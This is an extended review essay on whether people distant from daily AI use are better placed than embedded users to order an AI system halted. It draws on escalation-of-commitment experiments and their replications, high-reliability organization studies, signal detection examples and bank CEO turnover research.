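# Distance from Daily AI Use and the Capacity to Order a Halt

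## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a halt is an order to stop a run, suspend training, withdraw a deployed system or cancel a release. Every organization that builds or uses AI must decide who may give such an order. Some candidates are embedded users, who rely on the system in their daily work. Others know it only from a monthly slide or have never opened it. It is an open question whether these more distant people are more willing and more able to call a halt than daily users. Psychologists who study decisions have given reasons to think so, because involvement can blunt judgment. Economists and researchers who study dangerous workplaces have given reasons to think the opposite, because uninvolved people often know too little to judge.

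Someone deciding whether to halt a system can miss a harm by letting a dangerous system run, or make a needless stop by halting a harmless one. A person who halts everything will never miss a harm, so readiness to stop is not evidence of good judgment. Anyone comparing users with outsiders therefore has to count both errors and decide how much weight to give each.

### What a halt takes

A halt has four steps. Someone must notice a sign of trouble, judge whether it is bad enough to justify stopping, give the order with the authority to do so, and carry it out. In a small team one person may do all of this in a minute, but in a large company the steps usually fall to different people. Noticing requires access to the signs. Judging requires knowledge and a willingness to conclude that the activity should stop despite the losses this would cause. Giving the order requires the same willingness,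 plus authority. Organizations set out this authority in decision rights, the written rules on who may pause, end or restart an activity. Carrying out the order requires a technical means of stopping and staff who comply.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The halt then happens about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). Perfecting a single step, for example by finding judges who are always willing to order the halt, raises the figure only to 51 percent. Willing people help, but they cannot make up for a missing off switch or a warning that nobody passed on.

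Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a related distinction between control and oversight. They start with a definition of control from older management literature, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight mostly means watching what others do and correcting it afterwards. On their account, oversight prevents a failure only when it leads to control. An auditor who reads the logs of a dangerous run but can't reach anyone with the power to end it has overseen the run without affecting it. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection (their example), act faster than a person can react. Engineers have to build limits into these systems beforehand, so the halt depends on whoever wrote the rule.

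### Five kinds of distance

A person can be distant from a system by not using it, not having launched it, not depending on it, holding higher rank, or lacking first-hand information about it. In an ordinary office, some people are distant in one of these ways but not in others, though people often speak as if the five went together.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims. The head of claims has never used it, sits four ranks above the clerks and sees one chart a month. By use, rank and information, the head of claims is about as distant from the system as anyone in the building. But the head of claims also chose the system two years ago, launched it, and has since let so many clerks go that the department would miss its deadlines without it. A clerk who joined last month works in the system all day and sees every odd letter it produces, but had no part in buying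 it and could go back to the old forms tomorrow. The technician on the night desk can switch the whole system off but would not recognize a bad claims decision on sight.

The instruction to "give the decision to someone detached" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of distance. Organizations most readily provide distance through rank, but seniority doesn't remove a person's stake in the launch or dependence on the results, and senior people often launched the system themselves.

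Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same difficulty in company management. He argues that a person who takes part in every decision the system makes is a component of the process and cannot also oversee it. An overseer has to stand outside the process and have the power to take control away. But he considers boards of directors normally too distant from the AI application to do this well, so he assigns the job to operations managers, who sit between the board and the users. He bases this choice more on his theory of organizations than on data. He interviewed ten executives in Spain in 2023, mostly about low-risk uses such as hotel and airline pricing. They did ask for someone who knows both the business and the model and is independent of pressure inside the company, a combination that is hard to find in one person.

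### The case for detachment

The argument for letting outsiders decide starts from sunk costs, the money, effort and reputation that people have spent and cannot get back. These costs should not affect a choice about the future, but they do. People who backed a project may put more into it after bad news, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. One explanation is self-justification, in which people persist to show that their earlier decision was right. Someone who never backed the system has no such decision to defend.

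Dependence works differently because it need not involve any error of reasoning. When a halt comes, the embedded user loses a working day or misses a deadline. That loss is immediate and certain, and an outsider does not bear it. The harm that the halt prevents is uncertain and may fall on a stranger. A clear-headed user can therefore want the system to keep running when everyone else would be better off if it stopped.

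Habit is the subtler problem, because a user who has seen a hundred warnings come to nothing will read the next one quickly. The managers in Salgado-Criado's study described checking a new system closely and often, then switching to summary figures once it had performed well. He identifies over-reliance as the risk in that later phase. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and the loss of unused skills among the ways human control fails. Sociologists call the collective version "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed yet.

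Even organizations famous for safety feel these pressures. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, observed crews on American carriers, who are highly trained and whose own lives are at stake. They named stability and routine among the great threats to reliability. They thought the navy's constant rotation of staff helped, since young officers kept arriving with new ideas while the old chiefs argued for experience. They also called the navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it is not ready until the situation is far into the danger zone.

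Habit matters more to this argument than sunk cost does, because it can keep people from noticing an alarm, and they then have no reason to correct their judgment. People who know that pride is tempting them to continue can correct for it, at least in principle. The argument is incomplete, however, because detachment removes several reasons to keep a system running but supplies no reason to stop one. An official with no stake in the system may also have no curiosity about it, and may leave it running because nobody has complained.

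### The case for closeness

The classic statement of what outsiders lack comes from an argument about economic planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central authority could not run an economy as well as many separate people could, because only the people on the spot have much of the knowledge required. A panel of well-chosen experts can hold general, scientific knowledge. But much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skill is being wasted, or which ship is sailing half empty.

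Hayek further argues that local knowledge cannot be sent to the centre as statistics, and this is the part of his argument that bears on halts. A statistician has to group items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. In the insurer's office, the monthly chart may show that clerks corrected two percent of the drafts, as usual, but the new clerk knows that this month's corrections all concerned claims by widows and that the same clause was wrong each time. Somebody could add a row for that to the chart, but only after deciding it was worth recording.

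Reports lose more information as they move up an organization. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, used the term uncertainty absorption for drawing an inference from evidence and passing on the inference without the evidence. Suppose an engineer reads 3,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour, finds forty odd ones, worries about three, and writes "some anomalies, probably benign". The engineer's manager writes "passed, minor anomalies", and the board sees a green square. Nobody has lied, but the board cannot recover the engineer's doubt about those three transcripts. Structural secrecy is the broader term for the way divisions and ranks keep information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it.

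If knowledge is lost on its way up an organization, one remedy is to let people lower down make the decision. High-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organizations that run dangerous technology with fewer accidents than expected, recommends this. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, report that in these organizations authority "migrates to the people with the most expertise", whatever their rank. Aircraft carriers are a standard example. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and that nobody would penalize the sailor for being wrong. (Industrial firms have a similar rule, stop-work authority, under which any worker may stop a job that looks unsafe.) Rochlin and colleagues also noticed that only insiders could hear much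 of the danger. The radio chatter around a landing at first sounded incoherent to outside observers, while experienced crew monitored it for deviations and reacted almost at once to anything out of place.

Weick and Sutcliffe's main case is a fire. On the night of 4 May 2000, a crew began a planned burn at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. By three in the morning, most of the crew had gone down the mountain exhausted and the fire was more active than expected, so Mike Powell, who was in charge on site, telephoned for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request and said it would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. When the office answered again at half past seven, the dispatcher would release a crew only if Powell's team declared the fire an escaped one, which was what they were trying to prevent. The new crew arrived at eleven. The fire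 escaped at one in the afternoon, and after high winds two days later it destroyed 235 homes. Powell was asking for help and not for a halt, but the problem is similar, because the people who knew the state of the fire had to wait for a supervisor who was off duty.

Some details of the same story point the other way. Powell had rated the burn as low to moderate in complexity, using a scale that someone had wrongly posted on the internet. Agencies managing the neighbouring land, who were not running the burn, were already nervous because four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. Weick and Sutcliffe also remark that having a crew of twenty waiting with its equipment makes it harder for anyone to see reasons for calling the fire off. The neighbours had the better reason to stop before ignition, though Powell had the better view once the fire was lit. A single disaster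 chosen to illustrate a theory cannot settle which situation is more common.

The theory's defenders do not equate closeness with wisdom, either. Weick and Sutcliffe separate expertise from experience, since people often repeat the same experience without learning from it. Hayek conceded that the person on the spot needs information about the wider system as well as local knowledge. He argued that market prices convey this information, so a user of tin need only see that tin has become more expensive, without knowing why. An AI company has no comparable signal for danger. An embedded user may see that a run looks strange without knowing that another team saw the same thing last week, or that researchers elsewhere have traced it to a serious fault.

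These concessions leave intact a claim about which failures an organization can repair. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss a problem because they are fallible from those who miss it because they do not understand the system. A further review can help with ordinary fallibility but not with lack of understanding, because a second uninformed official would also be guessing.

### A worked example

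Signal detection theory, a method from statistics and psychology, distinguishes between how well a person can tell danger from noise and how much evidence that person demands before acting. The arguments so far have conflated the two. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI system raises 1,000 alerts in a year, and 50 of them are harmful. Each alert gives an observer an impression of danger, measured on a scale. For harmless alerts, these impressions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An embedded user knows the system well, so harmful alerts average 2 for that user, with the same spread. But the user is reluctant to order a halt and does so only when the impression is above 2.5. A distant official sees the system less clearly, so harmful alerts average only 1, and the official orders a halt whenever the impression is above 1.

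| Who decides | Harmful alerts caught (of 50) | Missed harms | Needless stops (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, stops above 2.5 | about 15 | about 35 | about 6 |
| Official, stops above 1 | 25 | 25 | about 151 |
| Official with the user's information, stops above 1 | about 42 | about 8 | about 151 |
| User, stops above 2 | 25 | 25 | about 22 |

The official catches roughly ten more harmful alerts than the user but also orders about 145 more needless stops, or about 15 for each extra harmful alert caught. The official therefore does better only if missing a harm is worse than making about 15 needless stops. That is probably not true for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice, but it surely is for a system that could help someone make a weapon.

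One can also calculate how bad a missed harm would have to be to justify each threshold. If d is the average impression that a harmful alert makes, and one missed harm is as bad as k needless stops, then with 19 harmless alerts for every harmful one, a person does the least total damage by stopping everything above d/2 + ln(19/k)/d. The user's threshold of 2.5 fits a k of just under 1, as though a missed harm were no worse than a needless stop. The official's threshold fits a k of about 11.5. Even if that were the true figure, the user would do less total damage than the official, although the official's threshold sounds far more responsible, because the user's better ability to tell harmful alerts from harmless ones would outweigh the user's reluctance to stop them.

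The last two rows of the table show the effect of each quality. If the official receives the user's information and keeps the same threshold, catches rise from 25 to 42 with no extra needless stops. A user who became slightly bolder, stopping above 2, would match the original official's 25 catches with about 22 needless stops instead of 151. In this model, an organization can reach the same good result by either briefing the official or emboldening the user, though in practice one may be much easier than the other.

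Knowledge matters less when the stakes are so high that almost any doubt justifies stopping. If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the poorly informed official should order a halt for nearly all 1,000 alerts, and even someone with the user's knowledge should let only about 155 harmless ones pass. But few organizations could survive so many halts, and people may soon stop carrying out an official's orders if they are nearly always needless.

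The example assumes that users demand more evidence than outsiders do, which is the point in dispute. It also covers only the judging step. A real user who is excellent at spotting problems and has a sensible threshold for acting may still have no right to order a halt.

### Whether an AI lab could bring itself to stop

Some people who write about AI risk had the same worry. In March 2023 Raemon, a member of the team behind LessWrong, an internet forum where many of them gather, posted *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (Raemon, 2023). The essay was about a plan then popular at AI companies, which was to use weaker AI systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe, increase their power step by step, and pause if the next step looked too dangerous. Most debate had been about whether the technical part could work. Raemon asked whether the company would actually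 pause, and argued that the plan required everyone in a position of power, engineers included, to treat it as a main part of the job "to be ready to stop".

Raemon doubted that this would be easy at any of the four steps. Dangerous signs would be subtle, and people find it hardest to notice things that would force them to abandon major plans. A manager who wanted to call a pause would face a staff waiting for instructions, some of them afraid of being laid off, and would feel pressure to postpone the conversation. Researchers who disagreed with the order could resign and continue the same work at another company, so the research would go on despite the halt. Raemon based these claims mostly on personal experience as a manager, and was unsure they would persuade anyone whose experience differed.

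One passage is evidence against the idea that higher rank brings useful detachment. A former worker at a biological laboratory told Raemon that staff there put in as little safety effort as they could get away with, and that the laboratory's leaders argued for the lowest safety classification they could defend. By that account, the leaders, though far from the bench, wanted to get on with the work like everyone else.

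In the comments under the essay, one commenter described a high-containment laboratory where the commenter's wife had worked with the virus that causes COVID-19. Staff there had gone through about a month of safety training and an exam, but still put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits signalled the need. The commenter attributed this to a feeling that nothing bad had happened so far. The account is second-hand and concerns a single laboratory, but it illustrates the habituation argument among people who knew exactly how dangerous their material was. After talking to others in the field, Raemon added that some of the rules are stricter than the hazard requires, and that people who work with the material have a fair idea of which ones, so a worker who ignores a warning may have grown careless or may know more than whoever wrote the rule.

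Another commenter concluded that a company with no worked-out plan for when and how to stop is "planning to continue into danger". A third said that the American government might one day take over decisions about advanced AI, and suspected that whoever was then in charge would have spent less time thinking about such questions than Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

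## Experiments on people who keep funding a failing choice

Psychologists have studied escalation of commitment in the laboratory for fifty years. In 1976 the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*, which tested whether people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross later drew on this research to advise replacing whoever made the original decision. For AI, this roughly means that the person who launched a system should not decide whether to halt it. The evidence for the advice is weaker than its popularity suggests.

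### Staw's two investments

About 240 business students each played an executive of an invented company whose earnings were falling. In the scenario, the board had found an extra $10 million for research and development in 1967, and all of it had to go to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Half of the students read ten years of sales and profit figures, chose a division, and wrote down their reasons. The other half were told that somebody else had already chosen.

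The story then jumped five years, and every student could divide another $20 million of the board's money between the two divisions in any proportion. A new sheet of results showed either that the division chosen earlier had returned to profit while the other sank further, or the reverse. Staw assigned the sheets at random, so the results did not depend on how good the first choice had been. The two random assignments, of responsibility for the first choice and of good or bad results, produced four groups.

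*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which used copies of Staw's case materials, gives his figures for the students who had made the first choice. After bad news, these students put about $13 million of the $20 million (64.8 percent) back into the division they had picked, compared with about $9.2 million (46 percent) after good news. Bad news made less difference among students who had inherited the choice, and they gave the failing division far less than those who had made it themselves.

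Staw measured how willing people were to continue, but he did not show that anyone had made a mistake. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students could not work out the return on the next dollar in either division, so they could defend almost any split. A struggling division may be the one where more money does the most good. Staw therefore could not count missed harms or needless stops.

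### Rival explanations

Staw explained the result as self-justification. All the students saw the same figures, but only those responsible for the earlier decision had something to defend, and responsibility had the largest effect when that decision looked bad. This is still the best evidence for his explanation. If he is right, a newcomer should not have this problem, because they have no past decision to defend.

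Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, gives less reason to expect newcomers to stop a failing project. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a manager has lost $60,000 and can either stop or spend another $40,000 on a 40 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Both options cost $60,000 on average. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that the pain of a loss is roughly proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. With losses in thousands of dollars, stopping then hurts by 36.7 units (60 to the power 0.88) and gambling by 34.5 (0.6 times 100 to the power 0.88), so the manager gambles.

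The manager does stop if the chance of recovery falls to 20 percent, because gambling then hurts by 46 units, more than stopping does. People also tend to give likely outcomes too little weight. Allowing for this lowers the figure to about 38.5, which is still slightly worse than stopping.

Glen Whyte, in papers of 1986 and 1993, used prospect theory to explain why people persist with a failing choice, without relying on self-justification. A successor sees the same $60,000 loss in the accounts as the person who caused it, and may gamble for the same reason, unless the successor treats the loss as somebody else's and starts counting from zero. Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat other people's losses as their own. Christopher Olivola reported in 2018 that people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

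A third explanation is that people persist to look consistent or competent. Frederick Fox and Staw found in 1979 that "trapped" administrators, whose jobs were insecure and whose policy met resistance, kept to their policy more than others did. Persisting can make sense for such a person even when it is bad for the organization, because a project that never officially fails doesn't damage their career. A newcomer has no earlier position to be consistent with, but may have a job that depends on the project.

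The simplest alternative to the usual reading of Staw's result, and the most damaging to it, is that people give more money to the division they prefer. People who choose a division usually like it better than the alternative. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) observe in *Preference-based escalation* that people who inherit the choice include both those who would have made it themselves and those who would not. Suppose, with invented figures, that after bad news anyone who favours the chosen division gives it $12 million and anyone who favours the other gives it $8 million. Almost all the people who made the choice favour the chosen division, so their group averages close to $12 million. If the inheriting group is evenly split, it averages $10 million. The difference in preferences produces a gap of nearly $2 million without anyone trying to justify an earlier decision.

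In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that responsibility for the first choice had no effect beyond that of agreeing with it. Participants who agreed with the choice but had not made it reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had made it. For an organization choosing who may halt a system, this implies that a candidate's opinion of the system matters more than whether the candidate signed the original contract. Replacing the person who launched the system with a new hire who is enthusiastic about it would therefore help little, and a sceptic from the launch team might do better than either.

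In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias toward flattering evidence in what people chose to look up after their decision had turned out badly. One might expect such a bias if people were defending themselves, and the finding contradicts a widely cited 1987 study. The result leaves open whether people read the evidence fairly once they had it.

### How well the result has held up

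Reviewers have generally treated escalation as well established. In the 2012 meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. This supports the sunk-cost part of the argument but weakens the case for replacing people, because a successor inherits the spending along with the project. A meta-analysis can also exaggerate an effect if researchers who find no effect tend not to publish, so direct attempts to repeat Staw's experiment deserve extra weight.

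Several of those attempts failed. In the mid-1980s Singer and Singer gave 96 people the version in which Staw had found the strongest effect, where participants were responsible for the first choice and then received bad news about it. They reinvested 46 percent of the money, compared with 64.8 percent among Staw's students. Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 students, changing the subject from research to advertising or product design. Every participant had made the first choice. Some saw five years of results and others saw five quarters, to test whether people persisted only because they thought it was too early to judge.

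| Experiment | Share reinvested after bad news | Share reinvested after good news |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, research spending | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, annual results, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, annual results, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarterly results, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, annual results, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
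| Advertising, quarterly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, annual results, New Zealand undergraduates | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarterly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven comparisons, people put slightly more into the project that was doing well. The unweighted averages are 54.1 percent after bad news and 55.2 percent after good. Some groups had as few as eleven people, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but if Staw's gap of almost nineteen points were typical, it should show up in the averages. All the participants were responsible for the first choice, so these experiments bear on whether people keep funding a failing choice of their own, but don't compare them with newcomers who inherit one.

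Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did make that comparison. They translated Staw's case into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, after excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants gave more money to projects that were doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, and it did not change how they reacted to bad news. The sample was about 1.5 times the size of Staw's, large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

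Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask the responsible students to write down why they made their choice, because writing might affect memory as well as commitment. This change may matter, since whoever launches a system in a company usually has to argue for it in writing first. If people mostly defend positions they have put in writing, the Polish experiment left out the part of responsibility that matters most at work.

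Other attempts have had inconsistent results. In one comparison, German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*, of which one failed and one had mixed results. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), was registered in advance and reported "partial support" for Staw.

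The effect may return when real money is at stake. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) rebuilt the experiment under the rules of experimental economics. They separated bad news from financial loss, which Staw's case had combined. People responded differently to bad news when it came with a loss and they had made the investment themselves. This gives some support to self-justification, because responsibility mattered, and to prospect theory, because the loss mattered.

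Evidence on sunk costs more broadly is also uneven. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket, and people's general attachment to things they own accounted for only about a third of this. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that the same participants showed the sunk cost effect in imagined scenarios but the reverse effect when they made real choices.

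The replications make it hard to treat Staw's original gap as a general fact about people who start things. Responsibility probably makes some people slower to stop, particularly when they face a real loss. But an organization that expects a large improvement from giving the decision to people who didn't launch the project is relying on an effect that often fails to appear.

### A test of replacing the decision-maker

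In *Knowing When to Pull the Plug*, a 1987 *Harvard Business Review* article, Staw and Ross suggested several ways to keep managers from persisting with failing projects. One was to replace administrators in the middle of a project, or have different people make the first and later decisions. Another was to make failure less damaging to managers personally, by telling capable ones that their decision had been reasonable at the time. Staw and Ross expected managers to find it easier to end a project if they no longer feared for their careers.

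Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tried both remedies on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The firm's management helped the researchers write a realistic case. In the case, a division had set aside $100,000 six months earlier for demonstrations and support staff to help win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Each participant, playing the division's general manager, could stop there or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20 percent chance of recovering the whole $100,000.

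In this case, unlike Staw's, stopping is the better choice on average, because it costs a certain $60,000 while continuing costs an average of $80,000. Half of the participants read that they had authorized the spending, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the person responsible had shown good judgment, and others read that the person had shown poor judgment in what could be seen as a disaster. Participants also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the rest, so a lower figure means they were more eager to continue.

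| Who authorized the spending, and the verdict | Chose to continue | Average chance of success required |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29.1% |
| Participant, poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) | 48.6% |
| Predecessor, good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) | 40.9% |
| Predecessor, poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) | 39.6% |

If one ignores the verdicts, replacing the person who had authorized the spending made almost no difference. Thirty of the 60 people who had authorized it chose to continue, compared with 26 of the 58 who had inherited it. The two groups also required nearly the same average chance of success, 38.9 percent and 40.3 percent respectively.

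Newcomers were much readier to stop than the people who had authorized the spending when both were told that the earlier judgment had been good. When told that it had been poor, newcomers were less ready to stop, though with groups of about thirty this difference could easily be chance. The reassurance that Staw and Ross recommended backfired because managers who heard that they had done well saw less risk in continuing and went on spending. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and be frank about the failure.

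The results also fit poorly with a simple version of prospect theory. The researchers worded the choices to match the verdict, so people who read a harsh verdict could "accept a loss of $60,000" and those who read a kind one could "save the remaining $40,000". Among those responsible, the loss wording went with much less gambling, although the theory predicts more. The researchers suspected that how risky the next step looked mattered more than guilt or disappointment, which fits how people's answers about risk varied with their choices. But the wording and the verdict changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

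Their advice has a drawback that the experiment could not show. Staw and Ross had also warned that people close to a project tend to hold back bad news, and proposed rewarding honest reports as much as good results. Dunegan and colleagues gave every participant accurate facts, so nobody had to choose whether to pass them on. In a real company, a manager who expects harsh treatment after a failure may stop sooner once the failure is plain, but also has a reason to hide it. With a dangerous AI system, the harm from hiding a failure could easily outweigh the benefit of stopping sooner.

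Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt re-examined replacing the decision-maker in *Does Change of Responsibility Reduce Escalating Commitment?* (2022). FORRT lists the study as mixed, and in the first of its two experiments they found no evidence of "temporal stability". Whether any benefit lasts matters in practice, because a successor who approves one more month of a system's operation then has a decision of their own to defend.

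Another idea was to leave the decision-maker in place and hold that person to account for how they decide, whatever the outcome. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Staw reported that this worked. FORRT's entry for the paper lists a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues as failed, though they kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could. They then ran a second experiment with stronger pressure to account for decisions. This popular remedy, like replacing the decision-maker, therefore has shaky support.

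### What the laboratory leaves out

In all these comparisons, launchers and newcomers read the same file, which helps isolate their willingness to stop. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the experiments compare how much evidence people demand before stopping, while holding constant how well they can tell danger from noise. A real successor or outside official seldom has the same information, because local knowledge is hard to pass on. A newcomer who stops a bad investment 10 percent more often in the laboratory might miss the signs that it was bad in an actual company.

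Staw and his successors also varied only one kind of distance, responsibility for the launch. No participant used what they were funding. If self-justification were the only problem, the new clerk in the insurer's office would judge the system more freely than the head of claims who launched it, even though the clerk is the one who uses it daily. Citing Staw to show that non-users should control the off switch therefore confuses using a system with having chosen it.

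These experiments also barely test the effects of habit and dependence. Armstrong and colleagues told participants that their version of the task typically took about 15 minutes, which is too short to get used to a warning or build a working day around a tool. Participants who withdrew money had no missed deadline to explain. If those pressures make embedded users reluctant to stop, a finding that responsibility had no effect in these experiments would not rule out a benefit from detachment.

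Staw's participants could not order a halt. They had to allocate all $20 million, and even a student who gave the failing division nothing left it open. The engineering firm's employees could refuse to spend more, which is closer to ordering a halt. But stopping was the better bet for every one of them, so someone who always stopped would have been right every time. To find out whether newcomers also abandon projects that deserve to continue, researchers would have to include such projects and record how each one turned out.

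## Bank and company records: new managers and distant overseers

Bank records contain much of what laboratory studies leave out. A banker lends to a business, learns months later that it is struggling, and has to decide whether to keep supporting it. The accounts show what the banker decided and, in time, how the loan turned out. A banker who expects a loss can set money aside from current profit (a provision) or accept that the money will not come back (a write-off). The closest a banker comes to ordering a halt is refusing further credit, since neither a provision nor a write-off stops the borrower's business.

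### New executives and old loans

Barry Staw, whose students had kept funding their own failing division, later looked for the same pattern among bankers. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected new senior managers to give up on problem loans more readily than the managers who had approved them, and the records supported this. Changes of executive predicted provisions for loan losses and write-offs, but not the reverse, so the pattern does not simply come from banks firing people whose loans had already gone bad.

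However, the executives did not leave at random. Directors who suspect trouble that the accounts don't yet show may bring in someone new to deal with it, in which case the clean-up is due more to their suspicion than to the newcomer's open mind. A newcomer also has a selfish reason to declare as many losses as possible in the first months, because people still blame the predecessor and later profits will look better by comparison. Accountants call this a big bath, and in the first year it can produce the same figures as an honest clean-up.

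Evidence from companies outside banking adds to the doubt. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) examined more than 3,000 American firms between 1992 and 2018. After a chief executive left unexpectedly, firms tended to report results that were poor for their industry and to start closing or selling parts of the business. Neither changed significantly after a planned succession or a departure through illness. If people closed failing projects simply because they had not started them, newcomers should have closed more after every kind of departure.

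Chulkov and Barron attribute the difference to what the new chief executive inherits. Chief executives are the first to learn that a project has failed. They can keep it going, which protects their reputation for a while, and leave before the failure becomes public, or someone may find out and fire them. In both cases, the sudden departure is a sign that the firm has failed projects to close, so a successor there may close more projects without being any more willing to stop things than anyone else.

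### Retirement at sixty

A natural experiment avoids this problem because a real event changes who decides, for reasons unrelated to how well things are going. India's government-owned banks have had dozens of these. Their chief executives retire at 60, like all Indian government employees, so the timing doesn't depend on how the bank's loans are performing. The government picks successors mainly by seniority. The outgoing chief executive has no say, and the successor learns of the appointment only about a month before starting, so the two have little chance to agree on a plan.

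Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 such changes at 21 banks between 2002 and 2013. For each change, they compared the bank with similar banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter. They found nothing unusual in provisions, bad loans, profits or lending in the year before each change, as one would expect if age alone decided the timing.

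In a newcomer's first quarter, provisions rose by about 1.1 percentage points of income. They normally averaged 13 percent, so this was an increase of 8.5 percent. Over the newcomer's first year, the bank also had about 44 billion rupees less in outstanding loans than the comparison predicts, or 7.04 percent of the lending of the median bank. (A few very large banks pull the average up, and against the average the fall is closer to 4.3 percent.)

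So newcomers did pull back, but it is harder to establish whether they pulled back from the right loans. Sarkar and colleagues tested several explanations and rejected the big bath partly because provisions had a more positive relation to the following quarter's bad loans when a new chief executive arrived than at other times. In ordinary quarters, allowing for current profits and current bad loans, banks set aside slightly less when more loans were about to go bad (a coefficient of −0.022). A new chief executive's arrival added 0.023, which brings the total to roughly zero. Newcomers' provisions therefore no longer tended to be lower when more loans were about to go bad, but they were still a poor guide to which banks would have more bad loans three months later.

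An honest clean-up should also change which borrowers a bank keeps. Bankers sometimes practise evergreening, which means lending more to a failing borrower so that it can keep paying interest and the loan looks sound. If new chief executives were ending this practice, they should have dropped loss-making firms and long-standing customers more often than other borrowers. Sarkar and colleagues found no sign of this in 44,316 records of borrowers and their banks. When the new chief executives announced their first results, their banks' shares fell by 1.7 percent over three days relative to what the wider market would predict.

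Sarkar and colleagues conclude that newcomers were protecting themselves. They could not yet tell which of their predecessor's loans were good and would be blamed for the bad ones, so they lent less and set more money aside. Like the official in the earlier worked example, they stopped more without judging better. The share prices are the weakest evidence, because investors may sell when an honest newcomer reveals unexpected losses, and the borrower records are more persuasive. Sarkar and colleagues also found no change in profits when government-owned companies outside banking changed chief executives, which fits their view that newcomers struggle most where the state of the business is hard to see.

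### New chief executives in a crisis

One of the three researchers later used the same retirement rule to study the global financial crisis, and found that new chief executives chose more carefully. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, compared 11 government-controlled banks that changed chief executive during the crisis with 16 that did not. In August 2008 India's central bank had begun to let banks ease the terms of a loan without classing it as bad. The policy could help a sound firm survive a cash shortage, but it also let a chief executive hide a loan that would never be repaid.

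Tantri followed loans to 4,758 firms over six quarters. Of these, 594 had not earned enough to cover their interest even before the crisis. Such a firm had about a 3.8 percent chance of getting a new loan from its bank in a given quarter. Under a new chief executive, the chance was 1.1 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 28.9 percent, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

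The firmer result compares weak firms with other borrowers. After a change of chief executive, weak firms lost 2.38 points relative to the rest, a shift unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may come from new chief executives lending more to healthy firms. The corresponding figure for eased terms is 2.59 points. Weak firms had only a 1.8 percent chance of getting eased terms in any quarter, which can't fall by 2.59 points, so the figure must reflect a change in the gap between the two groups, not the fall for weak firms alone.

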